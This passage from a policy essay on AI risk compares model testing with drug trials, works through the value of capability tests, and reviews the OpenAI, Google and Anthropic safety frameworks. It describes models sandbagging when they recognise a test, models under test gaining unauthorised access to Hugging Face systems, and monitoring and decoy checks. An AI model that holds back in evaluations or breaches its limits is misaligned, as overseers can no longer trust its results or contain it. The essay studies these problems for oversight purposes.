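A closer equivalent of dose is the amount an agent can do before a person checks it. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, where *h* is the chance at each step and *T* is the number of steps. In their illustrative simulation, *h* is normally 0.4% for financial harm, so an agent that takes 12 steps has a 4.7% chance of doing harm. With 24 steps the chance is 9.2%. (The authors write that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

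Shorter runs and lower spending limits therefore work somewhat like smaller doses. But when someone is attacking the agent in the simulation, *h* rises to 18% and the chance of harm over 12 steps rises to 91%. A limit that seems cautious in ordinary use may offer almost no protection during an attack.

Attackers also make trial results less reliable, because a criminal can wait for the general release before misusing a model. A tumour can't delay its response to a drug in this way. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

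Drug trials also rely on patients being mostly independent of each other. If 1,000 patients take a drug safely, doctors have something like 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. But 1,000 hospitals that use the same model may all be vulnerable to the same trick. Suppose each hospital has a 1% chance of a failure this year. With independent systems, about ten would fail. With one shared weakness, there could be a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of failures is the same, but if all the hospitals failed at once, the country might have nowhere to send its patients.

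Nagaraj and Lee find a less extreme version of this in their simulation. A company with a single agent needs the equivalent of $2,245 in reserve to cover repairable financial losses in all but the worst 1% of sessions. With 256 independent agents, it needs only $153 per agent. If the agents share a model, it needs $782 per agent, because they tend to fail together. Unlike patients, however, all copies of a shared model can be repaired at once if the developer hosts it.

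Finally, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, which a patient can't do with a tablet. Medicine has at least one similar case, the oral polio vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus that can spread from person to person and, rarely, regain the ability to cause paralysis. In 2016, countries stopped using the type 2 strain in routine vaccination, but outbreaks of virus descended from it continued for years, partly because health workers needed the same strain to fight them. Someone deciding whether to publish weights could learn more from this vaccine than from an ordinary drug trial.

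### Approving models like drugs

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator modelled on the FDA. It would keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and worked. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA to recommend that developers of general-purpose models be required to demonstrate safety, with further checks after release. Some US lawmakers have since proposed approval regimes.

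The best argument for this comes from the drug thalidomide. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. The burden was on the company to show that the drug was safe, and it couldn't. A rule like this would stop an AI developer from benefiting from having tested its model badly.

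Opponents reply that the FDA approves a drug for a particular use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Nobody could run a trial for each one, and a general verdict of "safe and effective" would mean very little. This is a good objection to copying the FDA's test of whether a drug works, but a weaker one to a rule about a few dangerous capabilities. A regulator could require evidence that the public can't use the flaw-finding model to attack hospitals, and wouldn't need to judge how well the model performs other tasks.

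Another difficulty is that developers may update a model every few weeks, whereas a drug's formula usually stays the same. Medical-device law partly addresses this problem. Manufacturers must get the notified body's approval for planned significant changes, and certificates last at most five years. An AI regulator could approve some kinds of update in advance, but extra training on software flaws would presumably still need a new review.

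Delay is a more serious concern. When the EU's stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, a shortage of notified bodies created bottlenecks. Lawmakers have had to extend the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission warned that overly strict requirements could lead companies to stop selling useful devices, which would harm patients too.

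The queue for AI could be much shorter. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, while only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks for severe risks. But a regulator would still need people who could test the most capable models, and most of those people work for the companies it would regulate.

The case for prior approval is strongest when a developer wants to publish weights, because the regulator can't undo the release. For a hosted model, a limited licence with a stopping rule could give much of the same protection with less delay. In both cases the regulator would have to weigh benefits to users against harm to other people. The FDA has an easier task, because the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit.

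### When repair cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee put the difference between repairable and irreversible harm into a mathematical model of AI agents. They treat the severity of a harmful action as its size multiplied by the part that nobody recovers:

severity = size × (1 − recoverability)

Recoverability is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the harm. If an agent sends $80,000 to the wrong account and these chances are 90% and 80%, recoverability is 72% and the expected loss is $22,400. If the payment is irreversible, recoverability is zero and the loss is the full $80,000.

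The authors then prove that, in their model, no amount of review and repair can replace prevention if the irreversible part of the harm is large enough. The company in their example limits its *expected shortfall*, here the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, to $2,500.

Suppose that under the worst attack the company considers, 0.594% of sessions include an irreversible payment of at least $50,000. These make up 59.4% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss there is at least:

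$50,000 × 0.00594 ÷ 0.01 = $29,700

This is almost twelve times the limit. In the simulation, the figure is about $148,000, because many payments are larger than $50,000. Even if review and repair eliminated every other loss, the company would still be far over its limit.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- Losses add up, and each control reduces them by a predictable proportion.
- Enough review or repair can bring repairable losses as close to zero as the company wants.
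- Review and repair do nothing to irreversible losses, which only prevention can reduce.
- The company measures risk by expected shortfall and considers a fixed list of possible attacks.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which nearly presupposes it. The authors acknowledge this limit. If a reviewer can block an irreversible payment before the agent sends it, review can partly replace prevention. In an earlier simulation in the same chapter, reviewers block actions in advance, stopping 90% of the harmful ones they check.

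With the simulated figure of $148,000, reviewers would still need to stop at least 98.3% of the irreversible payments to meet the limit, even if there were no other losses. In the earlier simulation, review alone leaves about 0.066% of sessions with an unblocked irreversible payment, or about 660 sessions a year for a company running a million. All these figures are illustrative, and the authors say that estimating real ones is still an open problem.

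In practice, it matters most whether the check comes before or after the action. Nagaraj and Lee count a separate approval process for irreversible payments as prevention. A person who reads the payment log the next morning can only try to repair the damage. An agent's designers should therefore first identify its irreversible actions, then either remove the agent's permission to take them or require approval each time.

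Organisations that use AI agents can sometimes make an action reversible, which surgeons can rarely do. If a bank holds an agent's large payments for 24 hours, staff have a day to cancel a mistake. A hospital can keep deleted records for a month before erasing them. But it can't undo a leak, because it has no control over a copy that has reached a stranger. An agent that books appointments should therefore never have permission to export the whole patient database.

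## What a test is worth and what it can cost

Testing a model for a dangerous capability takes money and time, and sometimes the test is dangerous too. A developer can weigh these drawbacks against the *value of information*, which is how much better it can expect its decision to turn out if it runs the test first. This value is zero unless at least one possible result would change the decision. For example, if the developer of the flaw-finding model will give it only to vetted defenders whatever the test results are, even a perfect test can't improve that decision.

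Option value comes from keeping a choice open until new information arrives. A developer that can run a test can seek that information instead of waiting for it, but has to decide how much to spend on the test.

### Putting a number on it

Suppose a developer must choose between open release, to anyone who wants the model, and gated release, to people who meet some condition. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous capability. Gated release counts as 0. Open release would bring 8 in benefits, but would cause a loss of 100 if the model has the capability. All the figures are invented.

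Without a test, open release is worth 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2, so the developer gates the model and gets 0. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model openly in the 90% of cases where that is safe and gate it otherwise. This is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

Real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about some safe ones. Suppose the best available test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones:

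| Model and result | Chance | Developer's choice | Outcome | Chance × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, test clears it | 81% | Open release | 8 | 6.48 |
| Safe, false alarm | 9% | Gated release | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, test catches it | 8% | Gated release | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, test misses it | 2% | Open release | 8 − 100 = −92 | −1.84 |

The total is 4.64. All of the gain comes from models the test clears, because after an alarm the developer does what it would have done without a test.

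A clear result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%. This is below the 8% at which open release breaks even, so the developer can go ahead. An alarm raises the chance to 47%, so slightly more than half of all alarms are false.

For a developer that would otherwise gate the model, the general formula is:

value of the test = (1 − *p*) × *c* × 8 − *p* × (1 − *d*) × 92

Here *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *c* is the share of safe models that it clears. If the calculated value is negative, the developer should ignore the test, which is then worth 0. With *p* at 10% and *c* at 90%, the value is negative when *d* is below about 30%. At a *d* of 30%, a clear result still leaves roughly an 8% chance of danger, so the developer has no reason to act on it.

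The same test can be very useful to one developer and useless to another, depending on what they believed beforehand:

| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without a test | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Open | 0 |
| 4% | Open | 2.18 |
| 8% | Either | 5.15 |
| 10% | Gated | 4.64 |
| 20% | Gated | 2.08 |
| 30% | Gated | 0 |

The test is most useful to a developer that is unsure whether to release or gate its model. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1%, it would release the model even after an alarm, which would raise that chance to only 7.5%. If it starts at 30%, it would gate the model even after a clear result. A developer that starts at 50% needs a much better test. If the test clears 90% of safe models, it has to catch more than 92% of dangerous ones before a clear result should change the developer's decision.

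### Why a clear result is weak evidence

A test can show that a model has a capability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because tools and techniques keep improving. This is awkward for a developer that restricts access by default, since a test is useful to it only when it finds no capability, and better tools can overturn that result.

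Suppose testers get the flaw-finding model to exploit 6 of 20 flaws, and the developer has decided that 10 would be dangerous. A year later, with better tools, the same model exploits 13. If the developer has published the weights by then, it can no longer restrict access.

One response is to set the alarm below the level that would be dangerous. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A score at that level suggests that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Lowering the score needed to trigger the alarm catches more dangerous models but clears fewer safe ones. In the example, if the test goes from catching 80% of dangerous models and clearing 90% of safe ones to catching 90% and clearing 80%, its value rises slightly, from 4.64 to 4.84. If it catches 99% and clears 40%, its value falls to 2.79, because the developer now gates most of the safe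 models too.

A model may also sandbag, or hold back in a test, perhaps after noticing signs that the task is artificial. Suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time and, when they do, perform like safe ones. The test then catches 40% of them instead of 80%, and its value drops by about four-fifths, from 4.64 to 0.96.

The score may not show that this has happened. Noticing a test takes some ability, so the models most likely to notice are probably among the most capable. A developer that measured its tests' detection rate on last year's weaker models would then overestimate how many of this year's dangerous models it will catch.

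OpenAI's fallback is to make a cautiously high estimate of what the model could do if it tried, which avoids relying on the low score. But if the estimate is high enough, no model can pass, and the developer might as well restrict access to every model without testing it.

Anthropic has run into a similar problem with ordinary tests. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing these tests is not, on its own, strong evidence that the risk is high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave it as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

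In the worked example, a test that flags every new model has a *c* of zero, so it is worth nothing to a developer that would gate anyway. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards without waiting for proof, as recommended in the example. The ambiguity did more harm outside the company, because Anthropic's uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking governments and other developers to act.

### Quick tests and laboratory studies

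OpenAI runs automated tests, or *scalable evaluations*, on every model that its framework covers. For biological weapons, these measure whether the model can supply critical information, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, at five stages from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a *deep dive*, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model.

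A laboratory study is slow because people do the work by hand, but it can reveal things a quiz can't. A model may be able to explain why an experiment failed and still be unable to help a beginner complete it, perhaps because the beginner doesn't notice the detail that matters.

Running the cheap test first can save money. Suppose an automated test costs nothing, catches 95% of dangerous models and clears only half of the safe ones. A laboratory study catches 90%, clears 95% and costs 2. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the developer's options, with the same 10% chance of danger, are:

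| Plan | Value after costs |
|---|---|
| Automated test only | 3.14 |
| Laboratory study of every model | 3.92 |
| Automated test, then a study after an alarm | 4.60 |

The third plan is best because almost half of the models never need the expensive study. Anthropic doesn't get this saving because quick tests no longer clear any of its models, so all of them need the study.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle its doubts about biology, but the results stayed ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A late result is useful mainly if it shows that the older model gave beginners real help with a weapon, because newer models then probably do too. A finding that the older model gave no help is weak evidence about its successor. So a late study may not change any release decision for a developer that restricts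 new models by default. It can still show whether quick tests predict what people manage in a laboratory, which is one purpose of OpenAI's deep dives.

Even when a test result arrives before release, waiting for it reduces the test's value. If the wait takes up a quarter of the time in which open release would have been useful, the benefit falls from 8 to 6, and the value of the original 80% test falls from 4.64 to 2.98.

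### What other people gain from the result

Tests can be useful beyond informing a developer's release decision. Astra found two new browser flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, who benefit regardless of what OpenAI decides about access.

A result can also serve as a warning. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra's hacking ability the day after reaching it, based on only a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. A hospital or a government agency can use a few weeks' notice to repair its most exposed systems, even if the result later proves to be a false alarm.

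Suppose each correct alarm gives defenders a warning worth 20. With a 10% chance of danger, the 80% test gives other people an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6, on top of the 4.64 from the better release decision. With a 30% chance of danger, the test doesn't improve the developer's own decision, but it gives other people an expected benefit of 4.8. These figures leave out the harm from false alarms, which could be large if hospitals shut down systems unnecessarily.

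A company that considers only its own release could therefore skip a test that the public would want, which is a good reason for governments to require or pay for some tests. A test's value also depends partly on prompt reporting, since defenders can't use a warning that a company hasn't shared.

### Subtracting the danger of the test

Suppose the test has a 1% chance of causing an accident, with a loss of 300. The expected loss is 3, so the 80% test is still worth 4.64 − 3 = 1.64. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 6 and the test is worth −1.36, so the developer shouldn't run it as designed. The break-even chance is about 1.5%, and a developer will rarely know the actual chance that precisely.

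Abandoning the test isn't the only alternative:

| Design | Dangerous models caught | Chance of accident | Extra cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first planned | 80% | 2% | 0 | −1.36 |
| Same test, stronger isolation | 80% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.64 |
| Fewer tools for the model | 60% | 0.5% | 0 | 1.30 |
| No test | – | – | – | 0 |

A weaker test can be the better one if it is much safer. The developer of the flaw-finding model might let the model write attack code but never run it, and accept learning less about what the model can do. Where better isolation works, it is usually preferable to a weaker test, because it makes the test safer without reducing what the developer learns.

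These sums include everyone's losses, but a company's may not. If 270 of the 300 would fall on outsiders and the developer ignored that share, it would put the expected loss at 0.6 instead of 6 and run the dangerous version. The people who approve a hazardous test should therefore have to count harm to outsiders, and preferably shouldn't be the people waiting for the result.

### Less restricted variants and dangerous findings

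A model that refuses to answer scores low on a test whether or not it has the ability being tested. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant. The company wants to approximate what a capable attacker could eventually get out of the model, including one who gets past its refusals.

The variant of the flaw-finding model would attack whatever its user pointed it at. Someone could steal it, or an employee could misuse it. The added danger may be smaller than it seems, because developers usually leave refusal training until fairly late and so already have earlier versions that refuse less. But an early version in storage is less dangerous than a variant with hacking tools and a week to use them.

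The developer can reduce the danger by keeping the variant on isolated machines, limiting who can use it, and deleting it afterwards. Deletion is realistic because, unlike with a published model, the developer should know where every copy is. These precautions are harder to maintain when the variant is sent to outside testers. OpenAI has said that it will give outside testers recommended security controls for its higher-risk tests, which helps, but the testers with the weakest security can still ignore them.

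Findings can be dangerous too. If the flaw-finding model breaks a hospital's software during a test, the developer could publish the fact that it succeeded, the method, or the working attack code. Regulators and most of the public need to know only that it succeeded. The hospital and the software's maintainers need the details, and need them first. Publishing even the success would show attackers that the attack is possible, but keeping it secret would leave defenders with no reason to hurry.

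Biologists faced a similar choice after two research groups made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. It reversed this advice in March 2012, after the researchers revised their papers, and both appeared in full. The choice was difficult partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. AI developers can avoid that problem by agreeing before a test who will receive which parts of the result.

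Publishing the test itself can also do harm, because the answers may end up in later models' training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench. Releasing a biology test could do more direct harm, since a beginner could learn what to ask from a good list of questions about making a pathogen.

### When the testers can't know the answers

To mark a model's answer, a tester has to know the right one. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is classified, which limits what OpenAI can test by itself.

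OpenAI can ask its models about nuclear weapons and check that they refuse. This tests a safeguard but doesn't measure what the models are capable of. If a model refuses 99 requests in 100, its one answer might be useless, or it might correctly solve a problem that has held up a weapons programme. OpenAI's testers couldn't always tell which. They also might not be allowed to keep the answer, because US law can treat details of weapon design as restricted even if somebody works them out independently.

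A government laboratory could run the test with cleared staff and tell the developer only whether the model had crossed a threshold. In the worked example, the developer needs only this to decide whether to release the model, so secrecy needn't make the test less valuable for that decision. But the result would be harder to trust because the developer couldn't check how the laboratory scored the test. The developer would also struggle to remove a dangerous ability that nobody was allowed to describe to it.

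This arrangement also requires a government with the expertise and a company willing to hand over an unreleased model. A developer in a country without nuclear weapons may have nobody to ask. It could reasonably assume that a model that is strong in general physics and engineering has some nuclear capability, and restrict the model's help with weapons.

### When to test, after Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, though the disclosed damage was limited, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate. That is a modest sum for a large AI company, but one fairly lucky accident is a poor guide to the average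 loss, since a similar accident could have hit a hospital.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was normal and that the industry had done it for years. He thinks the models are now strong enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If he is right, a long record of safe tests is weak evidence that the next test will be safe, because almost all of those tests were run on models that couldn't have done much damage.

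The worked example can take this into account. So far it has treated the chance of an accident as fixed, but a model that can't break into computers is unlikely to escape by doing so. Suppose accidents happen only when testing dangerous models, in one out of ten of those tests. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the overall chance of an accident is still 1%, and the test is worth 1.64 as before. At 8%, the test is worth 2.75. Above about 13% its value is negative, and at 20% it is −3.92.

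The more a developer suspects its model, then, the more dangerous the test becomes and the less likely a clear result is to change the decision. This is a reason to test early and repeatedly during training, when each new version is only slightly more capable than one the developer has already examined. The developer has to keep testing because an early result doesn't cover the finished model. METR lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment among the schedules that company policies set.

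It also argues for choosing containment based on what the model *might* be able to do. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous ability before isolating the model has to run the most informative test under the weakest protection. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by tightening its controls weeks before it confirmed the model's Critical ability. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure systems.

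A developer can also test whether the model respects limits before testing how well it can break them. OpenAI's decoy experiment does roughly this, although the company built it after the accident. If a model goes after decoys in half of the trials, the developer learns that it doesn't reliably respect limits before giving it any real opportunity to escape. A model that ignores the decoys may have recognised them, so good behaviour in this test isn't a reason to skip isolation.

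Safeguards designed for customers don't necessarily make a test safe. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But testers often have to switch such safeguards off to see what a model can do, so the test may be the most dangerous use anyone makes of the model. A company therefore can't approve a test just because it would be comfortable releasing the product.

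Monitoring during tests is now stricter too. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the activity is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Because an AI agent can do a lot in an hour, it would be better to pause first and investigate afterwards when an action can't be undone, such as sending data to an outside server, even if that means more interruptions.

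Skipping the test is still unsafe, because an untested model keeps whatever abilities it has and the developer's staff will probably go on using it. If a test is too dangerous to run, the developer should usually treat the model as though it had failed.

### How governments review risky pathogen research

Biology has a longer history than AI of studies that may be more dangerous than not knowing the results. In *gain-of-function* research, scientists alter a virus or another agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They may learn which natural strains to watch, but may also create a pathogen that causes a pandemic.

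Older US rules tried to weigh each project. In 2017 the health department set eight conditions for funding research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Five of them translate easily to a hazardous AI test:

| Condition for the pathogen study | Equivalent for the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|
| Independent experts find it scientifically sound | Someone outside the testing team agrees that the result could change a decision |
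| The potential benefits justify the risks | The value of the result exceeds the expected loss from an accident |
| No safer method would answer the question equally well | Copies of hospital software wouldn't serve as well as the live systems |
| The laboratory has shown that it can work safely | The test environment has withstood attacks by a comparable model |
| The researchers will communicate the results responsibly | Maintainers hear about flaws before the public does |

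The condition about safer methods is probably the most useful for AI, because software is easy to copy. Testers can build a replica of a hospital's network and let the model attack it, whereas virologists often have no convincing substitute for the virus.

The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), is stricter. It states that in some clear cases the benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research.

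The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), they include work that may make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and "mirror life", meaning microbes engineered from mirror images of natural molecules. Researchers must assess risks and benefits before applying for funding. A government board separate from the funding agency reviews projects that may fall under the ban. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for five years.

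A ban on a whole category implies that no likely result could be worth the danger. Reviewers don't have to estimate tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and researchers can't get around the ban with an optimistic forecast. But it works well only if people can tell what the category contains. In the article that Huxiu republished, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious-disease research in general. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

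Microbiologists also object that refusing to do research has dangers. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues for investing in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that helps detect and treat disease. The choice between isolating an AI test and cancelling it is the same, and better containment weakens the argument for a ban.

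That argument is weaker for AI in another way. A virologist who makes a more contagious virus creates a danger that may not otherwise exist. The flaw-finding model has its abilities before anyone measures them, so banning the test would only keep the developer from knowing about them. A ban makes more sense when the test creates a new danger, for example if researchers train a model to spread copies of itself across other people's computers to see how far it gets. A ban should also cover test attacks on live hospitals, since testers could learn nearly as much from a replica.

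AI developers could copy the separate review board more easily than the bans. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders, and its recommendations go to management, which wants the model finished. A reviewer who had no stake in the launch could quickly approve hazardous tests that met the five conditions in the table and refuse the rest.

The new policy barely restricts AI itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments where AI meets biology, including research done entirely on computers, and that the policy doesn't ban funding for biological research that uses AI. A test of whether a model can design a more contagious virus on a computer would therefore probably be monitored, while making that virus in a federally funded laboratory could fall under the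 ban. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It covers only federally supported research, so it doesn't apply to laboratory studies that AI companies fund themselves, though CIDRAP notes that the government will look into extending controls to private work.

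## Threshold rules: by capability and by expected harm

After testing a model, a developer needs a rule for turning the result into a decision. Most companies use a *capability rule*, which requires stronger safeguards if the model has a specified capability. A *risk rule* limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, and the developer assesses whether releasing the model would exceed that limit.

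### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each area it tracks. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording for biology and hacking, which comes to this:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a person |
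| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

The third area, AI self-improvement, has the thresholds for the pace of research described earlier. For the flaw-finding model, the rule has five steps:

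1. OpenAI runs its automated tests and adds a deep dive if they leave doubt. Suppose the model exploits 12 of 20 recent flaws, but a person has to guide it through the harder ones.
2. The Safety Advisory Group compares the evidence with the thresholds. This model looks High, and its need for guidance keeps it below Critical.
3. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development.
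4. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Against misuse, it considers how well they resist jailbreaks, whether monitoring detects harmful use, and whether only trusted users can reach the dangerous ability.
5. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's management decides, with oversight from a committee of the board.

The second and fourth steps require the most judgement. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The framework sets no pass mark for safeguards, so an outsider can't tell from it whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is enough.

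A capability rule also has no effect if the company hasn't set a threshold for the capability in question. In spring 2026, testers gave two new models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result triggered no requirements, and any limits on access to Mythos were the company's own choice.

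### Google's two levels and the safety case

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets two kinds of threshold for Google DeepMind's models. At a *critical capability level*, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A *tracked capability level*, new in this version, is a lower threshold and concerns harm that is significant but not severe.

| Area | Tracked level | Critical level |
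|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help for people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of significant harm | The same people get enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Hacking | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | The model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
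| AI research and misalignment | The model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out it undermining human control | AI progress accelerates substantially, or the model can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities |

Google defines its weapons and hacking levels partly by whether a model is expected to cause severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level in hacking without reaching Google's critical level. Outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened, because Google gives no figure for "severe" harm.

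Google also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below the critical levels, to catch models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely. If Google then decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company in a hurry could also do it to avoid an inconvenient warning.

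Before releasing a model that has reached either level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it also requires a *safety case*, a reasoned and checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

In a safety case for giving vetted defenders the flaw-finding model, the developer might claim that this won't noticeably raise the chance of a major attack on hospitals. To support the claim, it would have to show that vetting keeps criminals out, that monitoring stops those who get in, and that thieves can't copy the weights. It could test the vetting by hiring people to apply with false papers. If one in five got through, reviewers would know that the claim about vetting had failed. A developer filling in a checklist could mark vetting as done without testing whether it works.

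This approach is weak because the same company writes the argument and judges it. Google requires approval from "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. It also allows several exceptions. A small release to trusted testers can skip the full assessment if the same unnamed function accepts the risk, and Google may protect the weights less than it recommends if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere. Google's assessment can also consider how well other public models are protected, so the baseline for added harm can again shift.

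### Anthropic's move from conditions to reports

Anthropic began with strict if-then commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Safeguards came in fixed sets called AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a threshold required the next higher set.

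The policy has changed eight times since 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general case that the model is far enough from a threshold; allows six months between assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the one for AI research in two |
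| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires security against theft by sophisticated insiders at the third safety level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets an oversight trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
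| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose where it has cut material from public reports |

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the second standard unilaterally. The two standards differ most for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model show that even a malicious insider, up to the chief executive, couldn't use it to help cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes logging all critical development work, having AI search the logs for problems, and funding ambitious security research.

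Anthropic now publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards they have, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight trust in the table. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

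Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reads much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, makes eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in all situations is very unlikely. Another is that if it did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument for safety therefore depends mostly on the first claim, and critics can see that it is the one to challenge.

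Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and its tests often gave ambiguous results.

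Critics charge Anthropic with breaking a promise. They argue that the original commitment was valuable because it was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep, and that competition was foreseeable in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog is cited earlier as thezvi, is less absolute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he calls the company "frustrating" and argues that a developer can be the best available and still not be good enough.

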